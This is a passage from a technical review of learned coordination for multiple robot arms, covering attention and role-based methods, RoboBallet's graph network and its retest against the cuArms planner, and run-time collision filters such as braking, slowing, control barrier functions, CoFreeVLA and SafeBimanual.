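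### Jobs that need both arms in one place

Training the arms to attend to different objects could hurt performance when both have to work on the same one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the heavy bar. DAIR took 18.2 ± 8.6 steps, compared with 23.5 ± 6.0 without the attention term, and the domination rate fell from 56.1% to 52.6%. The difference in steps is well within the spread, but the term did not prevent the arms from cooperating.

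However, the researchers gave the network each end of the bar as a separate entry, or "interaction region", so each arm could attend to its own end and L could be close to zero. If the bar had been a single entry, the term would have pushed one of the arms to attend to something else. Whether the method works on a shared object therefore depends partly on how a designer describes that object to the network. A bar is easy to divide into two ends, but the right division of a towel, or of a part that the arms turn around between them, may change during the job.

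Lu and colleagues' masks avoid some of this difficulty because each arm receives the complete scene as well as the masked one, so the masks change the emphasis without hiding anything. On tasks that require both arms to move in step, adding the masks raised success from 9.5% to 15.5% without the skill module and from 17.0% to 25.0% with it.

Other researchers let training determine how much the arms' networks should interact. *Rethinking Bimanual Robotic Manipulation Learning with Decoupled Interaction Framework* (2025) gives each arm an independent model, which suits tasks that need little coordination. For tasks that need more, a separate module learns weights that set how much information the models exchange. The paper reports a 23.5% improvement over the best earlier method on seven simulated tasks.

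For two hands on one object, *DexDuet* (2026) goes further in the opposite direction from DAIR. Each hand has its own policy, but the two policies share one network, and each receives both hands' observations. The hands have to act precisely on the same object, so each must take into account what the other is doing to it.

### Assigning roles instead of objects

Another way to divide the work is to give the arms different roles. In *Stabilize to Act* (2023), one arm holds an object steady while the other works on it. This turns a two-arm problem into two single-arm problems, learning where to hold and learning how to act. The door job has the same structure. A holding arm moves very little, so it should be easier for the other arm to avoid than an arm doing its own task.

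In *VoxAct-B* (2024), the language instruction specifies which arm holds and which acts, with one version for each assignment. The policies output a target point in space for the gripper rather than joint angles, so the same acting policy can control either arm, provided that the arm can reach the point. Lu and colleagues argue that predefined roles are too rigid for tasks in which the arms cooperate more flexibly. Some tasks, such as rearranging eight blocks, have no holding role.

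Li, Jin and colleagues combine roles with reinforcement learning by training a separate policy for each sub-task, such as holding a bowl or operating an egg beater. Each policy has its own reward and critic. Because the network is built so that a mirrored scene produces mirrored movements, experience with the left arm also trains the right one. A final policy learns to imitate the sub-task policies and to assign each sub-task to an arm based on the scene.

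The sub-task policies succeeded in more than 80% of trials on all six simulated tasks. A single policy that controlled all 44 joints mastered only lifting a box and part of clearing a table, where both arms do much the same thing. Two single-arm policies that each had to learn both sub-tasks also did as well as the sub-task policies only on those two tasks. The researchers extended the method to four arms, with two holding the flaps of a cardboard box open while the other two put objects inside.

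A critic that estimated the total reward of both arms did worse than separate critics. Selfish rewards failed in the work of Ha and colleagues, but their arms had to make way for each other. In the tasks of Li, Jin and colleagues, each arm has an object and a role from the start, and its reward depends mostly on how well it handles that object. Separate rewards also discourage one arm from taking over the task, since the idle arm would receive little reward.

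Li, Pan and colleagues also used symmetry, but did not give the arms fixed roles. Both arms use the same policy, each from its own point of view, and the critic averages its estimates for a scene and for the same scene with the arms swapped. The policy moved eight blocks correctly in more than 70% of simulated trials and succeeded in 14 of 21 trials on real arms. Typical failures were knocking a block off the table and failing to grasp one because another was in the way.

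Although the two papers share authors, Li, Pan and colleagues did not use the disentangled attention term or compare their method with it. They say the earlier work had a different focus, avoiding conflict. For safety on the real robots, they limited how far each gripper could move and penalised large contact forces on the fingers. They don't report how often the arms hit each other. There was less reason for the arms to enter the same space than in the door task, because a gap separated the tables and grew to 30 cm during training.

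Policies that learn from demonstrations can become biased toward using a particular arm for a particular role. *BiRoAD* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a set of demonstrations in which 95% assigned the roles one way and 5% assigned them the other way. After training on this set, a policy called 3D FlowMatch Actor succeeded in 81.25% of tests with the common assignment but only 50.00% with the rare one. When arms share a workspace, this bias could also be a safety problem, because an arm kept in its usual role may have to reach across the other.

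Their remedy splits the features of the left and right arms, f_L and f_R, into a shared part and a difference:

m = (f_L + f_R) / 2 and d = (f_L − f_R) / 2

If a feature is 5 for the left arm and 1 for the right, the shared part m is 3 and the difference part d is 2. Swapping the arms leaves m at 3 and changes d to −2. One small network processes the shared part, which describes how the arms cooperate, and another processes the difference part, which describes which arm does what. The method adds the results back to the original features and doesn't require anyone to label the roles.

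With this addition, success rose to 90.50% for the common assignment and 63.25% for the rare one. With an equal mix of demonstrations, average success rose from 71.00% to 79.12%. Another policy, π₀, benefited less evenly. With an unequal mix, its success rose from 23.25% to 36.75% on the common assignment but only from 14.00% to 17.75% on the rare one, and the average gap between the two grew from 11.25 to 19.00 percentage points.

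## Graph representations for many arms

The attention network of Zhang and colleagues controlled two arms. For RoboBallet, published in *Science Robotics* in September 2025, Lai and colleagues at Google DeepMind, University College London and the robotics company Intrinsic trained one network to control up to eight. The arms must reach up to 40 points among obstacles, as in spot welding, and any arm can take any point in any order. Every 0.1 seconds, the network sets the speed of every joint, and these commands also determine which arm goes where and when.

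### The scene as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them. In RoboBallet, every arm, task and obstacle is a node. A task is a position and orientation that one of the grippers has to reach. Obstacles are boxes, and several boxes together approximate a more complicated shape.

An arm's node contains its seven joint angles, its seven joint speeds, and the time left on its current task. After reaching a task, an arm stands still for half a second to simulate work such as a weld. A task's node contains one number that indicates whether an arm has solved it. An obstacle's node is empty because its edges contain all the necessary data.

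The edges describe where things are relative to the gripper of the arm that receives the information.

| Edge | Data |
|---|---|
| Task → arm | Position and orientation of the task |
| Obstacle → arm | Centre, orientation and size of the box |
| Arm → arm | Position and orientation of the other arm's base |

Edges run from tasks and obstacles to arms but not back, since only the arms need commands. Edges between any two arms run in both directions. The network also receives two scene-wide values, the elapsed time and the share of tasks solved.

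An edge between two arms gives the position of the neighbour's base but not of its elbow. The network has to work out the elbow's position from the neighbour's joint angles, so it must learn the arm's shape during training. All the arms in these experiments were the same model, so a team with different types of arm would need further training.

### How one arm gets its next movement

Take two arms, 1 and 2, with two unsolved tasks, A and B, and no obstacles. Three edges lead to arm 1: one from A, one from B and one from arm 2. The network computes arm 1's movement in four steps:

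1. Small networks convert the data on the nodes and edges, and the data about the whole scene, into longer lists of numbers.
2. An edge network turns each edge into a message of 256 numbers. Its inputs are the sender's data, arm 1's data, the data on the edge and the scene data.
3. The network adds up the messages: M₁ = m(A→1) + m(B→1) + m(2→1).
4. A node network combines M₁ with arm 1's own data and the scene data, and a small output network turns the result into seven joint speeds.

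The 256 numbers have no assigned meaning, but a made-up example with only two numbers shows what the addition does. In this example, the first number is a pull towards A if positive and towards B if negative, the second measures crowding, and arm 2 is close to B.

| Message to arm 1 | At the start | After arm 1 solves A |
|---|---|---|
| From A | 0.9, 0 | 0, 0 |
| From B | −0.4, 0 | −0.4, 0 |
| From arm 2 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.7 |
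| Sum | 0.7, 0.7 | −0.2, 0.7 |

At first, the sum favours moving to A. Once arm 1 has solved A, the remaining pull towards B is weak and the crowding is still high, so the node network might hold arm 1 back until arm 2 has finished at B.

The network computes arm 2's movement at the same time, from arm 2's own three messages. Neither calculation includes the command the other arm is about to receive. If both arms start moving towards B, the network can correct this at the next step, when its input includes their new joint speeds.

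Two critics with the same structure estimate the return during training. They also receive the commands of all the arms, and each outputs one value for the whole scene. Old records in the replay buffer are therefore less misleading than for a critic that receives only one arm's action.

### Adding arms without adding weights

The same edge network computes every message, and the same node network updates every arm. A third arm adds another message to each sum but no new weights, so what the network has learned about avoiding one neighbour also applies to the new one. Ha and colleagues sorted the neighbours by distance for their recurrent network, but that isn't necessary here because the order of the messages doesn't change their sum.

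The amount of computation still grows, because every edge needs a message. With N arms, T tasks and O obstacles, there are

N(N − 1) + NT + NO

edges. The next table applies this formula to the training scenes, which had 30 obstacles, and adds the time that Lai and colleagues measured for each training step.

| Arms | Tasks | Arm–arm edges | All edges | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
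| 4 | 10 | 12 | 172 | 33 ms |
| 4 | 40 | 12 | 292 | 52 ms |
| 8 | 40 | 56 | 616 | 80 ms |

The number of edges between arms grows with the square of the number of arms. With eight arms, however, these edges make up only 9% of the total, so doubling the team roughly doubled the number of edges and made each training step about 50% longer. With 70 tasks and obstacles, edges between arms would outnumber the others only in a team of more than 71 arms. Many arms in a cell that large could not reach each other, and leaving out the edges between them would make the computation grow in proportion to the number of arms.

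After training, the system takes about 0.3 milliseconds on a graphics card, or 30 milliseconds on a single processor core, to plan each step for eight arms and 40 tasks. Even on the processor core, it plans three times faster than the arms move.

A network that accepts more arms than it was trained with may still coordinate them badly. The sum of the messages grows with the number of senders, so a network trained with four arms would receive larger totals in a team of eight than in training. Attention weights avoid this problem because they always sum to one. Ha and colleagues tested their policy on teams more than twice as large as those in training. Lai and colleagues trained models with four arms and with eight, but do not report how a model trained with four arms performs with eight.

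### How a collision becomes lost time

The reward at each step is

(newly solved tasks ÷ all tasks) − 15 × (arms whose command would have caused a collision).

The simulator stops any such arm for that step, so the arm loses 0.1 seconds. Unlike the space robot, the arm can never save time by pushing through a light contact.

Discounting discourages delay even without an explicit penalty. With the discount factor of 0.94 per step, a reward loses 46% of its value for every second of delay. Lai and colleagues note that, in theory, this should be enough to discourage commands that would cause a collision. But a single lost step has little effect. The reward for solving every task is at most 1, so delaying the whole job by one step lowers that reward by at most 0.06, while the explicit penalty is 15, or 250 times as large.

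Lai and colleagues report that adding this penalty reduced collisions and shortened execution. This is plausible, since every command the simulator doesn't have to block saves a step. However, they give no figures for training without the penalty or with a smaller one, so the size of each effect is unknown. They also found that collisions and execution time kept falling over the last two to six days of training. Since the penalty applied throughout, it is unclear how much of that decline came from the penalty and how much from longer training.

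Surprisingly, such a large penalty did not make the arms stand still. With 40 tasks, each is worth 0.025, so a single blocked command cancels as much reward as 600 tasks would earn. By the break-even rule for collision penalties, attempting the whole job is worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is below about 6%.

That rule assumes a collision ends the attempt, but here the arm continues at the next step. Whether the simulator blocks a command depends only on the scene and the arms' commands, so the critics can learn which movements are safe. Hindsight experience replay probably helps too. Lai and colleagues found it worked about as well as a carefully tuned reward for partial progress.

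Stopping the arms can also trap them. The learning algorithm, a modified version of TD3, trains a policy that always gives the same command for the same scene. If two arms block each other while the others are still, the scene barely changes between steps, so the policy may repeat the same blocked commands until time runs out. During training, random variation in the commands can free the arms.

### Speed with more arms

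Lai and colleagues trained the models on about a million random scenes. The models also performed well in a cell with a frame of aluminium struts, which was not among the training scenes.

To measure the benefit of extra arms, the researchers used 10 sets of 20 tasks and searched for the best positions for teams of four to eight arms. The average execution time fell from about 7.5 seconds with four arms to 4.5 seconds with eight. This is a 40% reduction, to 60% of the original time, although the paper calls it a 60% reduction.

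This is close to the best possible result. Four arms have five tasks each, while the busiest of eight arms have three, so a proportional drop would cut the time from 7.5 seconds to 4.5 seconds. If each task includes half a second of standing still, the busiest arms spent about one second moving per task in both cases, so doubling the number of arms didn't noticeably slow each one down. However, these are the shortest times found after optimising the arms' positions, so they leave out layouts in which the arms get in each other's way.

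In another test, with 10 sets of 10 tasks, optimised arm positions shortened execution by up to 33% compared with placing one arm at each corner of the table. Most of the improvement came from dividing the tasks more evenly, and the rest from shorter movements. Searching for good positions requires planning the same job for many layouts, which is practical only with a fast planner.

### Comparison with exhaustive scheduling

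Lai and colleagues also compared the policy with a search for near-optimal plans. They chose the tasks so that only one of the four arms could reach each one, which fixed the assignment of tasks to arms. For each arm, the search tried all 120 possible orders of its five tasks and several arm postures for each task. The conventional motion planner RRT-Connect computed the movements. The policy's execution times were about the same as the search's when it tried eight postures per task.

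The search planned for each arm as if the others were absent, so its times include no waiting or detours. The policy's times were close to these even though it also had to avoid three other arms, which suggests that avoidance added little time in this test.

Two features of the comparison favour the policy, though. It only had to bring the gripper within 2.5 cm and 15 degrees of each task, whereas the motion planner had to reach the exact position. Tasks that only one arm can reach are also likely to lie mostly outside the shared workspace, where the arms would rarely meet. Avoiding collisions could reduce efficiency much more for tasks in the middle of the table.

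### Physical arms and remaining limits

Lai and colleagues ran plans from a four-arm model on physical arms. They trained the model to keep a margin of 1 cm and added a reward for returning to the starting posture and a weak penalty for strong acceleration. They generated each plan in a simulator and smoothed it with software before the arms carried it out.

The margin is useful because smoothing can shift the path slightly and because the simulator checks for collisions only once per step. A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 5 cm between checks. The demonstration shows that the plans can run on real hardware, but Lai and colleagues report no collision or success rate for it.

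RoboBallet's tasks involve only reaching. The arms don't pick anything up, and the tasks can be done in any order, so the system as tested could not do the door job. Lai and colleagues suggest adding edges between tasks to represent a required order, but haven't tested this. The policy also isn't guaranteed to find a plan when one exists.

### A retest with a search-based planner

In *cuArms*, Huang, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that RoboBallet often failed to finish the whole job. They retrained its policy from scratch for the same welding task, which took about two days, and compared it with their own planner, cuArms, which doesn't learn.

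CuArms first builds a map of collision-free postures for each arm. It then searches for movements of the whole team, one step at a time. At each step, the search chooses the arms' moves in order of priority, and an arm blocking another must move aside if it can. If the search reaches a dead end, it backtracks and tries another option. Once it has a plan, cuArms looks for shortcuts and tries other ways of dividing the tasks.

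The durations in the table are medians. Those for the policy cover only the trials it completed.

| Job | Method | Trials completed | First plan | Refined plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 arms, 10 tasks | RoboBallet | 29 of 150 | 6.00 s | – |
| 4 arms, 10 tasks | cuArms | 150 of 150 | 10.61 s | 5.64 s |
| 4 arms, 40 tasks | RoboBallet | 50 of 150 | 24.25 s | – |
| 4 arms, 40 tasks | cuArms | 150 of 150 | 31.16 s | 16.56 s |
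| 8 arms, 40 tasks | cuArms | 150 of 150 | 25.35 s | 14.87 s |

On the trials that both methods completed, the refined cuArms plans were 20.1% shorter than the policy's with 10 tasks and 27.9% shorter with 40. They also reached the targets to within a millimetre. The policy produced fairly efficient plans much faster. Its total computing time was 0.11 seconds for 10 tasks and 0.42 seconds for 40, while refining the cuArms plans took roughly 30 and 90 seconds.

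Huang and colleagues attribute the policy's failures to two problems. In some trials, its commands would have caused a collision and the arms ended up in a deadlock, which can happen when the simulator keeps stopping them. In others, a gripper did not get close enough to its target.

Lai and colleagues report that their models solved 95% of tasks within 6 to 24 hours of training. Huang and colleagues' completion rates are much lower, but they count a trial as complete only if the arms solve every task. If each task independently had a 95% chance of success, the arms would complete all 10 tasks in 60% of trials and all 40 in only 13%.

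The measured rate of 33% for 40 tasks corresponds to about 97% per task, which is consistent with the original claim. The 19% for 10 tasks corresponds to 85% per task, and it is unclear why the retrained policy did clearly worse on the smaller job. Huang and colleagues also had less reason to tune RoboBallet than their own planner, and they didn't retest it with eight arms.

The cuArms results also suggest that crowding can cancel most of the benefit of extra arms. Going from four arms to eight shortened the refined plans by only 10.2%, compared with the 40% that Lai and colleagues found. However, the two tests used different tasks and planners, and Lai and colleagues optimised the arms' positions for each team size, while Huang and colleagues worked in a fixed cell. Huang and colleagues' simple method of assigning tasks may also have limited the gain.

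### Graphs and attention in later systems

*It Takes Two to Tangram* (Knaußt, Pompetzki et al., 2026) uses a similar graph network for assembly, but its nodes are puzzle pieces instead of arms. Its policy, GOMA, sets the speed and rotation of up to seven flat pieces that slide into a given shape. In the tightest puzzles, one piece can block another's way in, so the policy has to learn a workable order for placing them, which RoboBallet's tasks do not require.

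Their reward penalizes each pair of pieces that touch, but the simulator doesn't stop the pieces or end the trial. A collision can therefore push pieces out of place as well as waste time. In simulation, all the pieces can move at once. On the real robot, a single arm moved them one at a time, so collisions between arms were impossible.

Parimi and Williams use a two-arm model that resembles a single edge of the graph. When two arms' plans conflict, the model expresses the other arm's data relative to the arm it is planning for, much as RoboBallet's edges do. This keeps the model small, but it handles only one neighbour at a time, whereas an arm in RoboBallet receives messages from all its neighbours.

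Lai and colleagues suggest that attention could help in very large cells by learning which pairs matter. Several systems from 2026 use attention to connect robots. *Distributed Dexterous Manipulation with Spatially Conditioned Multi-Agent Transformers* (2026) applies it to arrays of small robots that handle objects together, and gives the network each robot's position in the array.

In *MAWAM*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used attention to coordinate up to four simulated arms. Their network learns from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. It predicts each robot's next movements and what its cameras will show, and each prediction can draw on those for the other robots. In a task where four arms pass a shoe down a line, the arms succeeded in 95% of trials with attention between them and in 39% without it.

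They also tested two physical robots with two arms each, in 30 trials per task.

| Task | With attention between robots | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting laundry in a bag | 53.3% | 36.7% |
| Folding a bath towel | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Handing over an umbrella | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| Average | 67.8% | 52.2% |

None of the three differences is conclusive by itself, because each rate has a standard error of 6 to 9 percentage points. The difference between the averages is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Fan and colleagues' rebuilt version of *MA-VLA* (2026), which also trains a shared network on demonstrations, averaged 48.9% on the same tasks. These success rates are only indirect evidence about safety, because a handover can fail through bad timing without any collision.

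*One for All, All for One* separates coordination from single-arm path planning. It gives each arm a copy of an already trained single-arm planner. A second network learns to adjust all the paths while the copies generate them. It is trained with a reward for the combined plan and a penalty for large departures from the single-arm paths. The method needs no examples of arms working together, and the trained network could coordinate additional arms without retraining.

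## Stopping, slowing or correcting actions during operation

A trained policy can still command movements that cause a collision, especially in scenes unlike those it was trained on. Run-time filters guard against this in four main ways.

| Response | Information needed | Possible guarantee | Lost time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when no safe continuation exists | Shape, position and braking ability of every arm, and all obstacles | No collision, if the model is accurate and nothing else moves | Waiting and restarting |
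| Slow down along the planned path | The path and the distance to the other arm | The route stays the same, but contact is impossible only if the arm can stop in time | Longer movements |
| Replace the action with the nearest safe one | How each command changes the distance between the arms | The arms keep a minimum gap as long as a safe action exists | Slower approaches and detours |
| Steer a trajectory while generating it | A cost that changes smoothly with the movement | None without a separate check | Computing before the arms move |

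### Stopping when no safe continuation exists

The stop in RoboBallet's simulator is instant, which is impossible for a physical arm. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s and decelerating at 5 m/s² travels another 2.5 cm before it stops. A filter for physical arms therefore also has to check whether they could still brake in time after the next movement.

Kiemel and Kröger (2022), in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, built such a filter for up to four arms. A network trained by reinforcement learning proposes an acceleration for every joint each 0.1 seconds. The filter then takes these steps:

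1. It computes the resulting movement and adds a braking movement that brings all the arms to rest.
2. It runs both in a physics simulator.
3. If all the monitored parts stay at least 1 cm apart, the arms carry out the proposed movement.
4. If not, they carry out the braking movement that the filter checked earlier.

The arms begin a movement only if they have a checked way to stop after it, so step 4 is always possible. This protects them even during training, when an untrained network moves them at random. However, one computer must control all the arms and have the position and shape of every obstacle. The guarantee doesn't cover a person or a separately controlled arm that moves into their path.

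The 1 cm margin allows for small errors. The simulated arms did not follow their commands perfectly, and the filter checked distances only 100 times per second. The smallest gap fell to 0.19 cm in one test, but the arms never touched.

Kiemel and Kröger measured the loss of efficiency on a simulated ARMAR-6 humanoid whose two arms each had to reach as many random targets as possible in eight seconds.

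| Policy | Targets reached | Episodes with a collision | Steps in which the filter braked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 18.57 | 64.8% | – |
| Filter added after training | 14.86 | 0% | 23.0% |
| Filter in training and operation | 16.08 | 0% | 9.1% |
| Same, with reward based on commanded positions | 17.60 | 0% | 7.0% |

With the filter added to a finished policy, the arms reached 20% fewer targets. Training with the filter reduced this loss to 13%, because the network learned to avoid movements that the filter would reject. The loss fell to 5% when the researchers calculated the reward from the arms' commanded positions, which avoids the delay before the arms reach them. This works because arms that never collide follow their commands closely. The loss due to the filter is therefore 5% if this improvement counts as one of its benefits, and 13% otherwise.

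The comparison also does not penalize collisions. If episodes with a collision scored zero, and the arms reached the same number of targets in every episode, the unfiltered policy would average only about 6.5 targets.

Training under a filter does not always reduce performance. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), policies for a simulated car matched or exceeded the baselines' return. The car is an easier case because it is safe once it has stopped.

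Even with a filter, the arms can still divide the work unevenly. When Kiemel and Kröger gave each of three industrial arms its own target, the arms reached an average of 4.46, 0.20 and 1.01 targets. When the arms received targets in turn, each reached about 1.7, and the filter braked in 5.1% of steps instead of 17.2%. The total number of targets reached fell slightly, from 5.67 to 5.07.

Crowding was a bigger problem. Two industrial arms, each with its own targets, reached 10.46 of them in total, almost twice as many as three arms did. The third arm seems to have hindered the others more than it helped, although the layouts may have differed in other ways.

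The filter's computing time also grows quickly with the number of arms. It monitored 151 pairs of links on ARMAR-6 and 610 on a four-armed version. An eight-second episode took up to 2.43 seconds to compute with two arms and 7.82 seconds with four, and the four-armed version did not always meet the 0.1-second deadline. Checking distances less often would reduce the computing time, but the arms would then need a larger safety margin and so more room. Kiemel and Kröger tested only a single arm on real hardware.

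### Slowing down along the planned path

An arm that slows down without leaving its path doesn't need a new route around fixed obstacles. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes an early version of this approach, meant to protect people near a single arm. A policy chooses intermediate goals a few times per second, while a shield checks the movement far more often. The shield calculates everywhere a person could be before the arm could stop. If the arm might enter that region, it brakes along its path.

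The guarantee assumes that no part of the person moves faster than 2 m/s and that sensor errors stay within a known limit. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, the shield must allow for the person moving 60 cm in any direction, so the arm may stop for a person who is walking away. The shield could use a smaller margin for a second robot arm if that arm's controller shares its planned path.

*Collaborative motion planning for multi-manipulator systems through Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Movement Primitives* (Singh, Xu and Chang, 2024) uses slowing to coordinate robot arms. A network trained by reinforcement learning builds a path for each arm from a library of ten human demonstrations, without accounting for the other arms. A movement primitive, which is a set of equations, then carries out each path. It moves the gripper like a damped spring, with an extra force that reproduces the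 shape of the demonstration.

A phase variable determines how far the movement has progressed. Its normal rate of change is α. When the grippers are closer than a set limit, the rate becomes

α(1 − e⁻ᵈ),

where d is the distance between them in metres. With a limit of 25 cm, apparently the value in their test, the rate drops abruptly to 22% of normal when the grippers come within range. It is about 10% at 10 cm and 5% at 5 cm. It reaches zero only when the two gripper positions coincide, so slowing down cannot rule out contact by itself. A separate repelling force pushes the grippers apart.

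Singh and colleagues simulated two arms following paths that crossed. With only the repelling force, arm 1 moved up to 12 cm off its path and arm 2 up to 14 cm. When arm 2 also slowed down near arm 1, these maximums fell to 1 cm and 13 cm. Arm 1 could therefore work almost undisturbed, but they do not report how much longer arm 2 took or when both arms finished.

Only arm 2 slowed down in this test. If both arms followed the same rule, both might almost stop near the crossing. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the method can cause deadlocks. The method also can't guarantee that the arms' other links won't collide, since the movement primitives control only the grippers.

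### Replacing an action with the nearest safe one

A third kind of filter changes a command as little as possible. It often uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the arms are safe. For example, h could be the gap between two grippers minus a safety margin. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

so h can shrink only at a rate proportional to its size. If γ is 2 per second, the gap may close at up to 40 cm per second when h is 20 cm, but only 10 cm per second when h is 5 cm. The grippers can come very close to the safety margin but never cross it.

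Suppose h is 20 cm and the policies move each gripper towards the other at 50 cm per second. The gap would close at 100 cm per second, but the limit is 40. The filter slows each gripper to 20 cm per second, because this pair of speeds meets the limit with the smallest total squared change. If the filter controlled only one arm and the other kept coming at 50 cm per second, the controlled arm would have to back away at 10 cm per second. Filters that coordinate both arms therefore disrupt the task less.

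The guarantee holds only if the filter correctly predicts how a command changes h and if a permitted command always exists. Physical arms need time to brake, so the calculation must include their speeds as well as the gap between them.

Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt (2024), in *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, tested how such corrections affect task success with a single arm. They placed a block on the table that had not been there during training.

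| Position of the block | Collisions without correction | Collisions with correction | Success with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the way | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Partly in the way | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Further away | 32% | 0% | 100% |

The uncorrected policy reached the target in every trial, including those in which there were collisions. The corrections reduced success only when the block stood directly in the way, because the arm sometimes had trouble finding a way around it. A small correction can keep the arm away from an obstacle without guiding it to the other side.

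### CoFreeVLA: stopping, recovering and retraining

*CoFreeVLA* (Liu, Ou and Zhang, 2026) combines stopping, slowing and correction in one system. Its filter predicts collisions with a trained network, whereas the filters above use calculated distances. Most of its six base policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learned mostly by imitating demonstrations, so the results might differ for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

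The predictor receives the gripper positions, features from the camera images and the next 16 planned actions. It estimates a collision risk score from 0 to 1, the smallest gap and the time until contact. It covers contact between the arms and between an arm and an object the robot is holding. Liu and colleagues trained the network on 200,000 simulated examples, labelled by a geometric collision checker, and then on 350 runs of the real robot. Missing a collision increases the training loss more than a false alarm does.

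During operation, the base policy proposes several short plans, and the system selects the one with the lowest predicted risk. The response then depends on that risk:

- At 0.30 or below, the arms carry out the next action at full speed.
- Between 0.30 and 0.85, they move at a fraction 1 − risk/0.85 of that speed. This is 65% just above the lower threshold and 41% at a risk of 0.5.
- Above 0.85, the system blocks the action and starts a recovery movement.

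The system chooses the recovery movement that minimises the predicted risk plus a penalty for large movements. The arms resume their task only after the risk has stayed at or below 0.30 for several control cycles. With a single threshold for both stopping and resuming, the arms could switch rapidly between the two whenever the risk was near it.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the base policies on recorded actions, giving each action a weight of

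e^(−κ · risk).

With κ = 3, chosen here for illustration, an action with a risk of 0.1 has a weight of 0.74, while one with a risk of 0.9 has a weight of 0.07. The policy therefore learns mostly from the safer examples, and the filter should have to intervene less often.

The researchers tested the system on a real two-arm robot, which had to pour beans, remove a pen cap, hand over a screwdriver, place tubes and nest cups. They report 30 trials for each combination of policy and task, with and without the system. The table gives the averages over the five tasks.

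| Base policy | Collision rate, without → with | Success rate, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| TinyVLA | 0.70 → 0.30 | 0.33 → 0.49 |
| OpenVLA | 0.60 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.56 |
| RDT-1B | 0.62 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.56 |
| SmolVLA | 0.50 → 0.22 | 0.46 → 0.61 |
| π0.6 | 0.43 → 0.19 | 0.55 → 0.68 |
| APEX | 0.38 → 0.16 | 0.58 → 0.76 |
| Average | 0.54 → 0.23 | 0.45 → 0.61 |

Collision rates fell and success rates rose for every policy on every task. Collision rates fell most in the bean-pouring task, from 0.63–0.93 to 0.20–0.32. Stopping to avoid a collision can increase success because a collision often ruins the attempt.

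The exact collision rates may be unreliable because some of them can't come from 30 trials. Eight, nine and ten collisions would give rates of 0.27, 0.30 and 0.33, but the individual results include 0.28, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.32. Either the number of trials varied or some figures are wrong.

Avoiding collisions also seems to have left some tasks unfinished. The average collision and success rates add up to 0.84 with the system and 0.99 without it, so at least 16% of trials with the system ended in neither a collision nor a success. Some of these trials may have failed because of stalls or false alarms, but others could have failed because of ordinary mistakes such as a bad grasp.

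Tests of partial versions with RDT-1B show what each component adds. "Blocked steps" are the control steps in which the filter stopped the policy's action. "Recovery success" is the share of blocked trials that returned to safe motion and completed the task.

| Version | Collision rate | Success rate | Blocked steps | Recovery success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.62 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Stopping only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 17% | 31% |
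| Stopping and recovery | 0.34 | 0.50 | 14% | 68% |
| With policy refinement, but no distance or time prediction | 0.29 | 0.53 | 13% | 70% |
| Full system with one threshold | 0.27 | 0.54 | 22% | 73% |
| Full system | 0.25 | 0.56 | 10% | 82% |

Stopping alone often left the arms stuck. Adding a recovery movement more than doubled the share of blocked trials that succeeded. Using two thresholds instead of one cut the number of blocked steps by more than half.

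Liu and colleagues do not report completion times, but the share of blocked steps gives a rough estimate of the delay. If a task needs 100 unblocked steps, blocking 10% of all steps raises the total to 111. With stopping alone, the total would be 120. The real delay could be longer, because the arms also slow down at moderate risk and may have to repeat movements after a recovery. Computing time matters less, since each prediction takes under 5 milliseconds and the base policy updates every 100 milliseconds.

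The filter can also stop a correct movement. Removing a pen cap requires the grippers to be close together. In one trial with APEX, the filter wrongly classified this closeness as dangerous and triggered a recovery that ended the attempt. APEX's success rate on the task still rose from 0.60 to 0.77. Liu and colleagues suggest adapting the thresholds to each task.

Unlike Kiemel and Kröger's braking filter, CoFreeVLA does not guarantee that the arms avoid collisions, and they still collided in almost a quarter of trials. Its task was also harder because it worked from camera images of real scenes and held objects, while the braking filter had exact shapes and positions.

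### Steering a trajectory while the policy generates it

A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and removes the noise in steps until they form a sequence of movements. A filter can steer this process before the arms move. After each of the last few steps, the filter estimates the finished trajectory, calculates how dangerous it is and shifts it to reduce the danger.

*SafeBimanual* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used five cost functions for this. They penalize collisions between grippers, collisions between held objects, misaligned objects, grippers that poke an object, and grippers that pull an object apart. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, chooses the relevant cost functions for each stage of the task.

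The researchers steered three policies, all trained on demonstrations, in eight simulated tasks. A trial with any of the five problems counted as dangerous and could not count as successful.

| Base policy | Success, without → with steering | Danger, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|
| DP | 20.7% → 36.0% | 45.6% → 20.9% |
| DP3 | 53.9% → 67.3% | 35.3% → 19.1% |
| RDT-1b | 36.4% → 48.9% | 50.8% → 35.3% |

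On average, the share of dangerous trials fell from 43.9% to 25%, and the share of successful trials rose from 37.0% to 50.7%. (The paper's text gives a starting success rate of 39.6%, which does not match its results for the three policies.) The share of trials that were neither dangerous nor successful rose from 19% to 24%. The increase in successes therefore accounts for most of the drop in dangerous trials, and the increase in harmless failures accounts for the rest.

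Steering depends on choosing the right cost functions. When Deng and colleagues applied all five to DP at once, danger was 42.5% and success 19.4%, almost the same as without steering. The cost functions can conflict, because one pushes the grippers apart while another keeps the distance between them fixed so that they don't tear a shared object. The one for gripper collisions also pushes equally hard at any distance, so it can disturb the arms even when they are already far apart.

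These results provide little evidence about collisions between the arms. Danger was 24.4% without the cost for gripper collisions, compared with 19.8% for the full method in the same test. It was 37.5% without the cost for poking. The cost for gripper collisions also covers only the fingertips, not the rest of the arms.

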